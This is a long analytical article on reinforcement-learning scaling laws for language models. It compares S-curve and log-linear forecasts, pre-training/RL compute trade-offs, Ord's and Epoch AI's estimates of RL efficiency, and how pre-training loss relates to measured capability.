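The paper is not entirely consistent about which choices affect speed and which move the asymptote. Its abstract says that how generators and trainers share their work mainly affects speed, while an appendix lists this as one of the few choices that move the asymptote. The paper also says that problem selection mainly affects speed, although removing easy problems raised the asymptote in the early comparisons. The most likely explanation is that a single flaw can hold back the whole run when the recipe is weak, while a good recipe has enough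 safeguards to tolerate it.

Longer rollouts, larger batches and a larger model all raised the ceiling of the finished recipe (see table), but longer rollouts and larger batches also slowed training at the start. Based on the fitted constants, the standard run had made 79% of its eventual gain after 5,000 GPU-hours, while the run with long rollouts had made only 18%. A team comparing the two runs at that point could easily have dropped the one with the higher ceiling.

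An asymptote therefore applies to a particular combination of model, problems and training recipe, and laboratories change all three between releases. An outsider who learned that a company's current RL run would level off at 61% could better predict that run, but could infer very little about the limit on the company's next model.

### Where the formula has worked

The formula assumes a fixed model and fixed training data. Most of the runs used one collection of about 53,000 mathematics problems. One run combined mathematics with programming, and the pass rate in each subject followed its own S-curve, but Khatri and colleagues call that result preliminary.

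The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems. This is normal practice for scaling laws and makes the curve cleaner, but it means the formula predicts performance on more problems of the same kind. With small batches, the model stopped improving on outside tests while its pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising, so even an accurate forecast of that pass rate would have been wrong as a forecast of mathematical ability.

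The forecast also depends on the run staying stable. The recipe modelled on DeepSeek's broke down after about 6,000 GPU-hours, which an S-curve doesn't predict. *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) reports that S-curves fit most of its RL runs but not the unstable ones. For those, it used the best score before the collapse as the ceiling. That is reasonable for comparing finished runs, but it doesn't help a forecaster, who has to make the prediction before knowing whether the run will collapse.

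*Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) applies the same formula to self-play, in which a model helps to generate its own challenges. Removing the final 30% of the data lowered the fitted asymptote by only 1.6%. Repeatedly removing a random half of the data gave asymptotes with a standard deviation of 1.1%. The paper still treats the fits as an additional way to compare algorithms, not as a substitute for long runs.

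### Two curves that fit the same data

These checks show that a curve is stable once the data include enough of the bend. An invented example shows what can happen before that point. Suppose a model's pass rate starts at 0.30, and a laboratory has measured it between 500 and 2,000 GPU-hours. The laboratory considers two S-curves. Curve 1 has A = 0.60, B = 1 and Cmid = 2,000. Curve 2 has A = 0.90, B = 0.79 and Cmid = 7,670. The table also includes a straight line, which adds 0.045 to the pass rate for every doubling of compute.

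| GPU-hours | Curve 1 | Curve 2 | Straight line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.360 | 0.362 | 0.360 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 | 0.405 |
| 2,000 | 0.450 | 0.454 | 0.450 |
| 10,000 | 0.550 | 0.631 | 0.554 |
| 100,000 | 0.594 | 0.830 | 0.704 |

The three curves agree to within about half a percentage point up to 2,000 GPU-hours. At 100,000 GPU-hours, they predict that the model will solve 59%, 83% and 70% of the problems, respectively. By then, more RL barely helps on the first curve but still improves the model on the second.

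More careful measurement would not help much. A test with 16,000 attempts, as in the ScaleRL experiments, has a sampling error of up to about 0.004, nearly as large as the gap between the curves. Differences between identical runs are even larger. Statisticians call a constant like A "weakly identified" when very different values fit the data almost equally well, as they do here.

Continuing the run helps much more. At 4,000 GPU-hours, Curve 1 predicts 0.500 and Curve 2 predicts 0.525, a large enough difference to notice. So the laboratory could soon tell which curve was better by doubling its compute. An outsider who has data from only the first 2,000 GPU-hours can't tell which is better, and should give a range of forecasts that includes both predictions.

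### Why the middle of an S-curve looks straight

The straight line in the table fits because an S-curve is nearly straight in the middle. Let s be the share of the total gain that the model has made so far. The slope of the ScaleRL curve, per tenfold increase in compute, is then

slope = 2.3 · B · (A − R0) · s · (1 − s)

where 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10. The product s(1 − s) is largest halfway through, at 0.25. It is still 0.21 when the model has made 30% or 70% of its gain, so between those points the slope stays within 16% of its maximum. At 90% the product is only 0.09, and the curve has clearly flattened.

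In a log-linear relationship, every tenfold increase in compute adds the same amount to performance. This is the simplest description of the middle of an S-curve, and it can be accurate there without predicting where the middle ends.

The length of the straight part does give some information about whether it will continue. The stretch from 30% to 70% of the gain covers about a fivefold increase in compute when B = 1, and less than a threefold increase with the B of 1.92 from the standard ScaleRL run. For it to cover a hundredfold increase, B would have to be about 0.37, which would also make the approach to the plateau very gradual. A straight line over a hundredfold range of compute would give a laboratory good reason to expect it to continue for a while, but one over a threefold range would not.

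Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known claim that RL scales log-linearly. In the interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (February 2026), Patel said that RL had no publicly known scaling law like the ones for pre-training. Amodei replied that other companies had published log-linear results for mathematics contests, and that Anthropic had found them on many other kinds of tasks. "We're seeing the same scaling in RL that we saw for pre-training," he said.

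Amodei has access to far more evidence than any academic group, and his claim fits what others have measured. But he didn't give slopes or say how much compute the results covered, so nobody outside Anthropic can extend the trend line or estimate how soon it might bend.

The comparison with pre-training is also loose, because a pass rate can't exceed 100%, so a log-linear rise on any one test has to end. Overall progress could continue, because a laboratory can move on to harder tasks when the old ones are nearly solved. Amodei described such a sequence, from mathematics contests to programming and then to many other tasks, and he expected the growing variety to make skills carry over more widely, as it had in pre-training. Progress across all these tasks together could look roughly log-linear, even though progress on each one follows an S-curve and levels off.

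With log-linear progress, each equal step also takes ten times as much compute as the one before. The philosopher Toby Ord's pessimistic reading of OpenAI's charts starts from this point.

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a straight-line trend in which the model's pass rate on its training tasks grew log-linearly with the number of RL steps. It also reports that accuracy on held-out tasks rose smoothly. Steps are an imperfect measure of compute because the length of the rollouts can change. On some tests, Muse Spark first improved by thinking longer, then learned to use far fewer tokens, and then began to write longer solutions again. Khatri and several colleagues also did their work at Meta, so both the S-curve and the straight line come from the same company.

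Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two descriptions. At the University of California, Berkeley, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model twice, once on mathematics problems and once on mathematics plus some programming. They fitted an S-curve and a straight line to the first 200 updates of each run. Both fit the data almost perfectly, and on many tests they were nearly indistinguishable. The team then continued training to 350 updates, nearly doubling the total compute.

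The mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line. The mixed run levelled off, so the S-curve predicted its average score and several individual test scores more accurately, while the straight line overestimated them. The two runs started from the same model and shared most of their problems, and nothing in the first 200 updates had shown which formula would predict better.

Predictions were most reliable for mathematics tests and less reliable for programming and planning. They were also less reliable for single tests than for the average across tests. Results outside the training subject were generally hard to predict. When Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two different models on the same mathematics problems, the models' scores on many other kinds of task moved in opposite directions.

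They also offer a theory of why both formulas fit. In their simplified model, RL mostly shifts probability towards reasoning strategies that work. They prove that an S-curve and a straight line both closely approximate a limited part of this process, with an error that grows roughly with the square of that part's size. The error stays below 1% when the probability of choosing a good strategy changes by up to 30 percentage points. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including a single training problem, but the experiments support the same practical conclusion, that a close fit over a short range gives very little evidence about which formula is right.

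### A joint law for pre-training and RL

All of these curves start from a finished base model, but a forecaster also needs to know how the result of RL changes as the base model improves. Testing this properly requires pre-training many models and applying RL to each, which is extremely expensive with large language models.

Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, made it affordable by using chess. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters to predict the moves in human games. Next they trained the models on worked examples that consider several continuations before choosing a move. Finally they applied RL with chess puzzles, where the reward was 1 if the model found every move of the solution and 0 otherwise. The law below comes from 36 combinations of pre-training and RL, with models of 20 to 680 million parameters:

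R = f(L) + g(N, T) · log10(C_RL / C_ref)

R is the pass rate on puzzles of medium difficulty, L is the pre-training loss, N is the number of parameters, T is the number of pre-training tokens and C_RL is the compute used for RL. C_ref is a fixed reference amount of RL compute, 10^20 FLOP. The first term, f(L), is the pass rate when C_RL equals C_ref, and it rises as the loss falls. The second term adds g(N, T) to the pass rate for each tenfold increase in RL compute above C_ref, and subtracts it for each tenfold decrease below. g(N, T) is larger for models with more pre-training, and depends more on the number of tokens than on the number of parameters.

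So a better base model starts ahead and also learns faster from RL. Pre-training loss predicted the models' ranking after RL very well, with a rank correlation of 0.93 in absolute value at low RL compute and 0.99 at high. As noted earlier, two models with the same loss can still have very different abilities if one has had more RL. In the chess law, the loss is a good guide when comparing models that have had the same amount of RL.

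The law is log-linear because only the runs with 20 million parameters went far enough to fit a full S-curve. Shen and colleagues derived it from the ScaleRL formula by approximating a small part of the S-curve with a straight line, and they describe the asymptote as weakly identified in their data. On easy puzzles, the strongest models were already close to the plateau, where the slopes were small and the law worked less well.

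To test the law, the team left out one run at a time and predicted it from the others. The typical error in the pass rate was about 0.02 when they also had to predict the pre-training loss, and about 0.01 when they used the measured loss. Then they left out all the runs of one model size at a time. The error was between 0.013 and 0.017 for the three smaller sizes, and 0.048, about three times as large, for the largest, which had 680 million parameters. The result for the largest size is the most relevant to forecasters of frontier AI, who have to predict models larger than any in their data.

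The law also gives the best way to divide a fixed compute budget between pre-training and RL. When the budget is small, most of it should go to pre-training, because a weak model finds too few solutions for RL to reinforce. As the budget grows, further pre-training helps less and the best RL share rises. In experiments with the smallest of the four models, that share rose from 5% to 32%. On the frontier that Shen and colleagues calculated from the law, it rose from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to 28% for one with 680 million.

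These percentages apply if the developer wants to maximize pass@1, the chance of success on a single attempt. For pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, RL helped the larger models very little, and more pre-training was often the better use of compute. The calculations also stop at 10^21 FLOP, about a hundred-thousandth of the usual 10^26 FLOP threshold. The share could plausibly keep rising at larger scales, but the 28% figure comes from small chess models and can't be used to estimate the share at a frontier laboratory.

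There is some evidence that the pattern extends beyond chess. Shen and colleagues pre-trained a language model with 1 billion parameters on mostly mathematical text, then applied RL to 14 versions pre-trained on between 10 and 200 billion tokens. Again, versions with a lower loss had a higher pass rate after RL, and those pre-trained on more tokens improved faster. All 14 versions had the same number of parameters, so the study didn't test the effect of model size.

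Such results are hard to combine, partly because each team measures RL compute differently. Khatri and colleagues count GPU-hours, which include time when chips are idle, so better scheduling can improve their curve without reducing the number of calculations. Shen and colleagues count about 10 FLOP per parameter for each rollout token: two to generate it, two to check it against a reference copy of the model and six for training. A legal threshold in FLOP would fit the second method much better than the first.

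### Dividing compute within an RL run

A developer who has decided how much compute to use for RL still has to choose between more attempts at each problem, more problems per update and more updates. Multiplying these three numbers gives the total number of rollouts. In *IsoCompute Playbook*, Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2026) looked for the best combination in about 120,000 GPU-hours of experiments with three language models.

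They found that the best number of attempts per problem rises with the budget and then levels off. In one set of experiments they tried up to 2,048 attempts, but 512 remained the best choice at the highest budgets. More attempts make the model more reliable on easy problems it can already solve and give it a better chance of finding a rare success on hard ones.

Khatri and colleagues had found that the number of attempts made little difference, but they compared only 8 to 32 attempts and kept the total number of rollouts per update fixed. The two results are compatible, since the number of attempts may not matter over that narrow range even though it does over a wider one.

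The Chinchilla law gives developers a comparable rule for pre-training. The RL rule transfers less well because the point at which extra attempts stop helping depends on the model and on the number and difficulty of the problems. Two common safeguards for keeping a run stable, rewarding varied output and keeping the model close to its starting point, improved training on easy problems but destabilised it on hard ones. Cheng, Xie and colleagues had to find a stable recipe for each set of problems before any regular pattern appeared. A small laboratory could use their method, but it would have to repeat much of the work for its own model.

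### Predictions at 10 and 100 times the compute

Zheng and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested predictions over a much wider range, which was feasible because their game-playing networks were small. In October 2026 they published results for the space shooter Starpilot and for Craftax, a game in which their larger networks temporarily fell behind smaller ones.

Zheng and colleagues first needed a measure of performance that rises smoothly with compute. The usual measure is mean return, the average score per game, but a player may improve for a long time without earning many more points and then reach an area full of them. They instead used Elo ratings, which come from chess and depend only on who beats whom. Both games are for one player, so they had each pair of networks play the same set of levels separately and counted the higher score on each level as a win. They gave a player that moves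 at random a rating of zero.

Each tenfold increase in compute added about 241 rating points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax. With a difference of that size, the stronger network wins about four times out of five. The team fitted these log-linear trends to runs of 10^15 to 10^17 FLOP, then trained with 10 and 100 times the top of that range.

| Game and compute | Predicted Elo | Actual Elo |
|---|---|---|
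| Starpilot, 10^18 FLOP | 1,152 | 1,111 |
| Starpilot, 10^19 FLOP | 1,393 | 1,312 |
| Craftax, 10^18 FLOP | 2,043 | 2,088 |
| Craftax, 10^19 FLOP | 2,267 | 2,186 |

The errors correspond to about 6 percentage points in the win rate at 10 times the compute, and about 11 at 100 times. Predictions of mean return were much worse. In Starpilot, a line fitted the early data well but predicted the later results poorly, and in Craftax, it didn't fit even the early data.

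Errors of this size are small for a hundredfold extrapolation, but both predictions at 10^19 FLOP were about 80 points too high. In Craftax, the last tenfold increase in compute added only 98 points, less than half of what the line implies. This might be the start of a plateau. It might also be an artefact, because the 10^18 FLOP figure is the best result from several network sizes, while at 10^19 the team trained only the size their formula recommended. Two games are too few to decide between these explanations.

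The formulas predicted the best network size for 10^18 FLOP to within 3% in Craftax and 31% in Starpilot, and even the larger error reduced performance only slightly. The biggest Craftax run reached 54.0% of the maximum score, compared with 20.6% for the best previously published result. It also used 135 billion frames of the game, compared with 4 billion for the earlier result.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge, though, that an Elo rating only compares the members of one group, and may be of little use where the score itself has an important meaning. Regulators would have this problem, because the rating doesn't measure what a network can do. Even if they knew that next year's model would beat this year's on four tasks out of five, they wouldn't know whether it could design a pathogen.

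Zheng and colleagues also argue against the existence of scaling laws for arbitrary RL environments. Their evidence is the temporary reversal in Craftax, which depended on a detail of the rules. The way out of the first level is always open, while on every other level a player has to defeat at least eight enemies to open the way to the next. Fighting and entering the dungeon therefore competed on the first level, and they might not have competed under a different rule. The team had to leave the lowest budget out of one of its Craftax fits because of the reversal.

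If such a small detail can reverse the effect of network size, no formula can hold for every environment. A formula could still hold for a particular environment or a family of similar ones. A language model trained on thousands of environments might also progress more smoothly, because the reversals would happen at different times and partly cancel out. The Craftax experiments can't show whether this happens, because each network learned only one game.

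### Longer tasks

Mathematics problems and short puzzles are convenient for research because each rollout takes little compute and the answer is easy to check. Much of the practical interest in RL is in agents, models that use tools over many steps to complete a task such as repairing software. Khatri and colleagues left agents to future work. Later studies of agents have found some regular patterns, but they measure somewhat different things.

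*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) compares models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, a test in which an agent plans a trip. Larger models did better with every reward tested, but the size of the advantage depended on the reward. With one reward, going from 3 to 7 billion parameters raised the success rate by 15.8 percentage points. A scaling law for agents would therefore need to specify the reward as well as the model and the compute. Three model sizes are also too few to establish the shape of a curve.

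*EdgeBench* (2026) covers more tasks and much longer periods. It tracked how five models' scores on 134 tasks improved over 12 hours of work in each environment. The average score followed the same kind of S-curve as in ScaleRL, and a fit to the first 6.5 hours accurately predicted the rest for all five models. The S-curve also described smaller experiments lasting 28 and 72 hours. Compute here is measured as time spent interacting with an environment, so the result doesn't show that the same curve would hold for compute spent on updating a model's weights. It does suggest that S-curves are common when a system learns from feedback on long tasks.

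Scores followed a regular curve when averaged over many tasks. Scores on individual tasks were noisy and followed different paths, and the error of the fit fell steadily as the average included more tasks, from one to all 134. A company could use such a curve to plan for how much more useful its agents will become, but not to predict when they will gain a particular skill.

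## How much capability reinforcement-learning compute buys

A laboratory with a well-fitted curve can predict how far one run will get. Forecasters usually need a cruder figure for how much models improve when companies use ten or a hundred times as much compute on RL. No company has published enough data to calculate this, so outsiders have estimated it from charts that OpenAI showed at its product launches and, since November 2026, from the pre-training losses that OpenAI and Anthropic have released.

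RL also changes how much compute a finished model can use productively. A reasoning model usually does better when it writes more before it answers, which takes more inference compute. A company pays for RL once per model but pays for inference every time someone uses the model, so the cost of the gains depends heavily on which of the two produces them.

### Ord's slope calculation

The best-known estimate, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, is pessimistic. *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, published in November 2025, starts from two charts that OpenAI released with o1. One shows how the model's score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose with more RL compute, and the other shows how it rose when the finished model could think for longer. OpenAI left the numbers off the compute axes, but a later version of the charts gave relative values, and each axis covers about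 a hundredfold increase.

With 100 times more inference compute, the score rose from about 20% to 80%, or 30 percentage points for each tenfold increase. With 100 times more RL compute, it rose from about 33% to 66%, or 16.5 points for each tenfold increase. RL therefore needs about twice as many tenfold increases for the same gain. Going from 20% to 80% takes 100 times more compute with inference and about 10,000 times more with RL.

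Ord rounded a little here. At exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase, RL would need about 4,300 times the compute, so a small error in reading the chart changes the answer a lot. In general, a gain that takes k times more inference compute takes about k² times more RL compute, so ten times more RL compute is worth about three times more inference compute.

Ord checked the rule against OpenAI's later charts. One shows AIME scores during the training of o1 and then o3, covering a thousandfold increase in RL compute for o1 and another tenfold increase for o3. Over the whole range the score rose from about 26% to 88%, which is 15.5 points per tenfold increase and close to the original slope.

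He also compared finished models. OpenAI gave o3 about ten times as much RL as o1, so o3 should match o1's scores with about a third of the tokens, and it did. GPT-5 matched o3 with about a third of the tokens on SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, and on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions. The GPT-5 result is weaker evidence. It fits the rule only if GPT-5 received ten times as much RL as o3, and OpenAI hasn't said how much it received. Any other improvement in GPT-5 would also have saved tokens.

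Ord then estimated how much more RL compute it would take to match a jump like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Each such jump took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Andy Jones's 2021 work on board games and a 2023 analysis by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson both suggested that 100 times more training compute is worth about 1,000 times more inference compute, or three tenfold increases. RL needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain, so matching the jump would take six, or about a million times more RL compute.

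OpenAI could still scale up RL with little extra total compute because it started from almost nothing. If a developer increases RL compute tenfold from 1% of pre-training compute, total training compute rises by about 9%. Once RL uses as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5 and brings no larger gain than the previous one. Ord expected a further jump or two in reasoning ability before RL scaling began to require large increases in total compute.

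### Epoch AI's reply

The most detailed reply is Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026). Epoch AI agreed that when a model can solve a task by thinking longer, extra inference often seems more efficient than extra RL. It also agreed that RL makes harder tasks possible largely by teaching models to use longer outputs well. It disagreed about the size of the effect and how long the cost would last.

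Ord read his slopes from only a few data points, for one company's models and mostly one mathematics test. Slopes like these often depend on details that outsiders can't see.

The slope of an RL curve also depends on the recipe. Epoch AI pointed out that in Khatri and colleagues' experiments, ScaleRL's curve was more than twice as steep as GRPO's on comparable tests, though with far less compute than o1 or o3 used. In Ord's calculation, if OpenAI doubled the slope of its RL curve and the inference curve stayed the same, the two would be equally steep, and the factor of 10,000 would fall to 100.

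We can only guess whether OpenAI has done so. While RL was a small part of its training bill, the company had little reason to economise on it. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had probably made considerable progress since then, mainly through better and more varied tasks. The slope did not get steeper between o1 and o3, so any progress must have come later.

Epoch AI also responded to Ord's conclusion that companies will keep paying for the gains through longer reasoning. It argued that the price of any given level of ability falls quickly. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to score 27% in April 2025. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens were more expensive, so the cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or roughly fivefold a year.

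Epoch AI roughly estimates that the cost of having a model do a given task generally falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a task that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $5,000 a year later and $500 the year after. The savings come from cheaper chips, more efficient software, shorter reasoning and small models trained to imitate large ones. The trend could slow, and it may already be slower than it looks, because these small models tend to do better on benchmarks than in other work.

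Falling prices help people who use an existing ability more than they help a company trying to develop the next one, and Ord was asking what it costs to push the best models further. The two positions are compatible, because each new level of ability may be very expensive at first and cheap two years later.

Ord's comparison of the slopes accurately describes o1 and o3 on a mathematics test, and he is right that half the slope means squaring the compute needed for the same gain. The figure of 10,000 is much less certain for other models and tasks, because a better recipe can change the slope and because the straight lines are presumably the middle of S-curves. The millionfold estimate is even less certain, because it combines two rough exchange rates, and an error in either changes the number of tenfold increases. If the RL slope were two-thirds of the inference slope instead of half, the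 estimate would fall from a million to about 30,000.

An exchange rate between RL and inference compute also makes sense only for tasks that either can make possible. Epoch AI noted that RL has enabled models to complete tasks that earlier models could not complete with any amount of inference. These include many of the tasks used by METR, an organisation that measures AI models by the length of the tasks they can complete.

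### Bits per rollout

Ord linked the shallow slope to how little information RL provides. He estimated that RL gives a model less than a ten-thousandth as much information per FLOP as next-token prediction does.

A verdict of right or wrong carries this much information, in bits:

H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

where p is the chance that the attempt succeeds. If success and failure are equally likely, the verdict carries one bit, which is the maximum. At a 10% chance of success it carries 0.47 bits on average, and at 1% only 0.08. The length of the rollout makes no difference.

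In pre-training, every token carries information. Chinchilla's loss of 1.97 equals about 2.8 bits per token. The longest rollouts in the mathematics setup of Khatri and colleagues had about 14,000 tokens, and a pre-training text of that length would provide about 40,000 bits. Each rollout provides only one verdict, which carries at most one bit. Even with 2,048 rollouts per update, 7,400 updates produce about 15 million verdicts, or less than two megabytes of information, for a model whose weights take up about 16 gigabytes.

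RL works surprisingly well given these numbers. In the September 2026 conversation with Patel, Millidge attributed this to the one bit being nearly all signal, unlike most of what a model learns by copying text.

The Chinchilla law supports part of Millidge's explanation. In the corrected fit, 1.82 of the 1.97 is loss that even an ideal predictor would have, so more than 90% of those 40,000 bits are noise. But the remainder is about 3,000 bits, compared with at most one from the rollout. The explanation also requires most of those 3,000 bits to be irrelevant to the task, perhaps because they concern phrasing or people's names. That is plausible but would be hard to measure.

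A lack of information can't by itself explain a shallow slope. If RL needed 10,000 times as much compute as pre-training for every gain, its curve on a logarithmic scale would lie further to the right but be just as steep. For the slope to be shallower, RL has to become less efficient as training continues.

Longer rollouts could have this effect. DeepSeek's R1-Zero wrote longer and longer answers during training, from a few hundred tokens to around 9,000. If length grows in proportion to the number of updates, total compute grows with the square of that number. A hundredfold increase in compute then allows only ten times as many updates and ten times as many verdicts. If ability rises with the logarithm of the number of updates, this alone halves the slope. Developers can limit rollout length, so this part of the inefficiency may be avoidable.

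A few bits can also have a large effect when they select among things the model can already do. Choosing the best of 1,000 known strategies takes only about 10 bits, whereas describing a new strategy could take thousands. The small amount of information in RL is therefore easiest to reconcile with its large effects if pre-training has already supplied most of the skills.

### New skills or old ones

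Researchers have argued since 2025 about whether RL can build new skills or only brings out what the base model could already do. If it only brings out existing abilities, the gains from more RL compute eventually stop at the base model's limit, whereas if it can build new skills, developers can keep adding them with more compute.

The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

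pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

and researchers average this over all the problems in a test. At a high k, the measure is closer to the share of problems that the model can solve at all.

In an invented example, a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of 100 problems. After RL, it has a 90% chance on each of 60 problems and no chance on the other 40.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After RL |
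|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 54% |
| 8 | 57% | 60% |
| 16 | 81% | 60% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 60% |

In this example, RL made the model more reliable, so the RL-trained model is far better for anyone who needs one good answer. But the base model solves more problems when both get many attempts.

Yue and colleagues reported this kind of crossover in 2025. Base models matched or overtook their RL-trained versions when k was large, and the team concluded that RL mainly sharpens reasoning that the base model already tends to produce. But in the same year, NVIDIA's ProRL researchers trained a small model for much longer than usual, on a wider range of tasks, and reported that it solved some problems on which the base model failed in every attempt. Shen and colleagues mention further conflicting results from 2025. Yuan and colleagues found that RL can combine skills from pre-training into new ones, while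 Sun and colleagues saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and complete failure on others.

One problem is that pass@k counts lucky guesses as successes. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of getting a problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. A base model with a high score at k = 1,024 may have guessed many of the answers.

Shen and colleagues' chess experiments largely avoid this problem, because a lucky guess would have to get every move right and the researchers can check each move separately. RL hardly improved pass@16 for the larger models, much as Yue and colleagues would have predicted.

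On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard ones, it could bring out correct moves that had been almost absent before, but it also strengthened some wrong moves. These effects partly cancel out in the average, so a flat pass@16 doesn't prove that RL taught the models nothing.

This is the best evidence so far, because it shows both kinds of change under controlled conditions, but it is limited to chess models with no more than a billion parameters. The "almost absent" moves must also have appeared occasionally, since RL can reinforce only moves that the model sometimes finds.

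RL can in principle produce skills that nobody demonstrated. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess and Go from the results of games against itself, without human games to imitate. Shen and colleagues explain that this approach isn't yet practical for language models because they have so many possible outputs that a model starting from random behaviour would almost never earn a reward.

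The distinction between improving an existing skill and adding a new one matters less on long tasks. Suppose a task has 20 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time, so it completes the whole task about once in a million attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model will complete the task more than a third of the time. RL has only improved the model at each step, but people who rely on the model or worry about it now have a model that can do the whole task.

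A separate question is whether the skills carry over to tasks outside the training environments. In the conversation with Patel, Millidge described a possible future in which models are extremely good at everything people put into a benchmark or environment but get stuck elsewhere. He thought this unlikely because RL already produces some generalisation in practice.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

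Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, holds a version of the view that RL brings out existing skills. In the post where OpenAI published its losses, he described pre-training as the stage that creates a model's hard-to-predict abilities, and RL as one of several ways to draw them out. He wrote that GPT-4's base model could already use chains of reasoning productively, and that this led OpenAI to train the later reasoning models. He acknowledged that such reasoning greatly increases what a model can do without lowering its loss.

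In December 2026, Kaplan replied with data that show how large this effect can be. He compared the losses of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models with their scores on Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The public scale, from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, has arbitrary units, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The figures below are Kaplan's, as given in a Chinese press report, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

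| Model | Pre-training loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so the Claude models' losses can't be compared with the OpenAI models' losses. The scores are also not strictly comparable between companies, because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one. Comparisons within one company avoid both problems. Epoch AI's public index also provides an outside check for o1 and o3, giving them similar scores of about 143 and 147.

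From GPT-4o to o3, the score rose by 22 points while the loss barely changed. That gain is slightly larger than the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 on the public scale. GPT-4.5 scored 12 points lower than o3 despite having a clearly lower loss. A forecaster ranking these four models by loss would have put GPT-4.5 first and seen almost no difference among the others.

The results in the table are consistent with pre-training still mattering. Neither GPT-4o nor GPT-4.5 is a reasoning model, and GPT-4.5, which has the lower loss, scored 10 points higher. GPT-4.5 might have scored much higher still with the kind of training that produced o3. Epoch AI analyzed why OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, and explained that scaling up post-training on a large new model takes many experiments and a lot of high-quality data. OpenAI was short of time because it was competing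 with other laboratories.

Crediting the whole 22 points to RL would also be a mistake. Post-training includes other steps, such as training on worked solutions, and developers improve these steps from one model to the next. The base models may also differ despite their equal losses, because OpenAI measured the loss only on its own code. Most importantly, o1 and o3 write far more tokens before answering than GPT-4o does, and this extra inference compute raises their scores.

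The clearest evidence of how large that benefit can be comes from Claude. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025) compares Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's first reasoning model, with Claude 3.6 Sonnet. Ord plotted the newer model's scores against the number of tokens it used, drew a line through them, and measured how far the older model's score fell below that line at the much shorter length of its responses. He counted this gap as the gain from RL at a fixed length and the rest of the improvement as the gain from longer reasoning.

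| Test | Gain at the same length (points) | Gain from longer reasoning (points) | Share from longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord had to assume that both models came from the same base model. Kaplan's figures make this more plausible, because the two have the same loss to three decimal places. An earlier analysis by Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI had credited about half the gain to RL and half to longer reasoning. They compared the older model with the newer one after switching off the newer model's thinking mode. The newer model still wrote about twice as much, so the RL half included some of the benefit of longer reasoning.

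Ord's percentages are useful for working out who pays, since the developer pays for longer reasoning on every use. They are less useful for separating RL's contribution from that of longer reasoning, because most of the gain needed both. RL taught the newer model to use chains of reasoning up to 30 times as long, and without that training the extra tokens would have helped much less.

The step from o1 to o3 comes closest to a public measure of how much capability RL compute adds. OpenAI increased RL compute about tenfold, and the score on Anthropic's index rose by 6.5 points. Other improvements probably contributed, so RL probably accounts for less than the full gain. One such step is not enough to calculate a slope, and the difference between the two models is only about 4 points on the public index.

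The figures for 2026 look different, because pre-training began to improve quickly again. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a METR analysis of OpenAI's data, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. According to 机器之心, METR also noted that ECI scores have not sped up by nearly as much. A given fall in loss now goes with a smaller rise in ability than before, at least on this index.

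Loss and score are only loosely connected in Anthropic's recent models. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 4.7 points more than Fable 5, with a loss only 0.002 lower. An internal model from August 2026 had a lower loss than Claude Opus 5.5 (0.238 compared with 0.243) but scored 1.6 points less. Over the longer run, the two measures move together. Anthropic's internal model from November had both the lowest loss (0.225) and the highest score (186.3).

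Kaplan, quoted by Faisal, concludes that loss tends to set a lower bound on ability but no upper bound. The lower bound presumably depends on the developer doing a reasonable amount of post-training, since a base model alone is of little use for most tasks. The lack of an upper bound is the larger problem for forecasters, who can't say how much more capable RL and longer reasoning would make a model with a given loss. It is also the main issue in the dispute over using loss to limit AI development.

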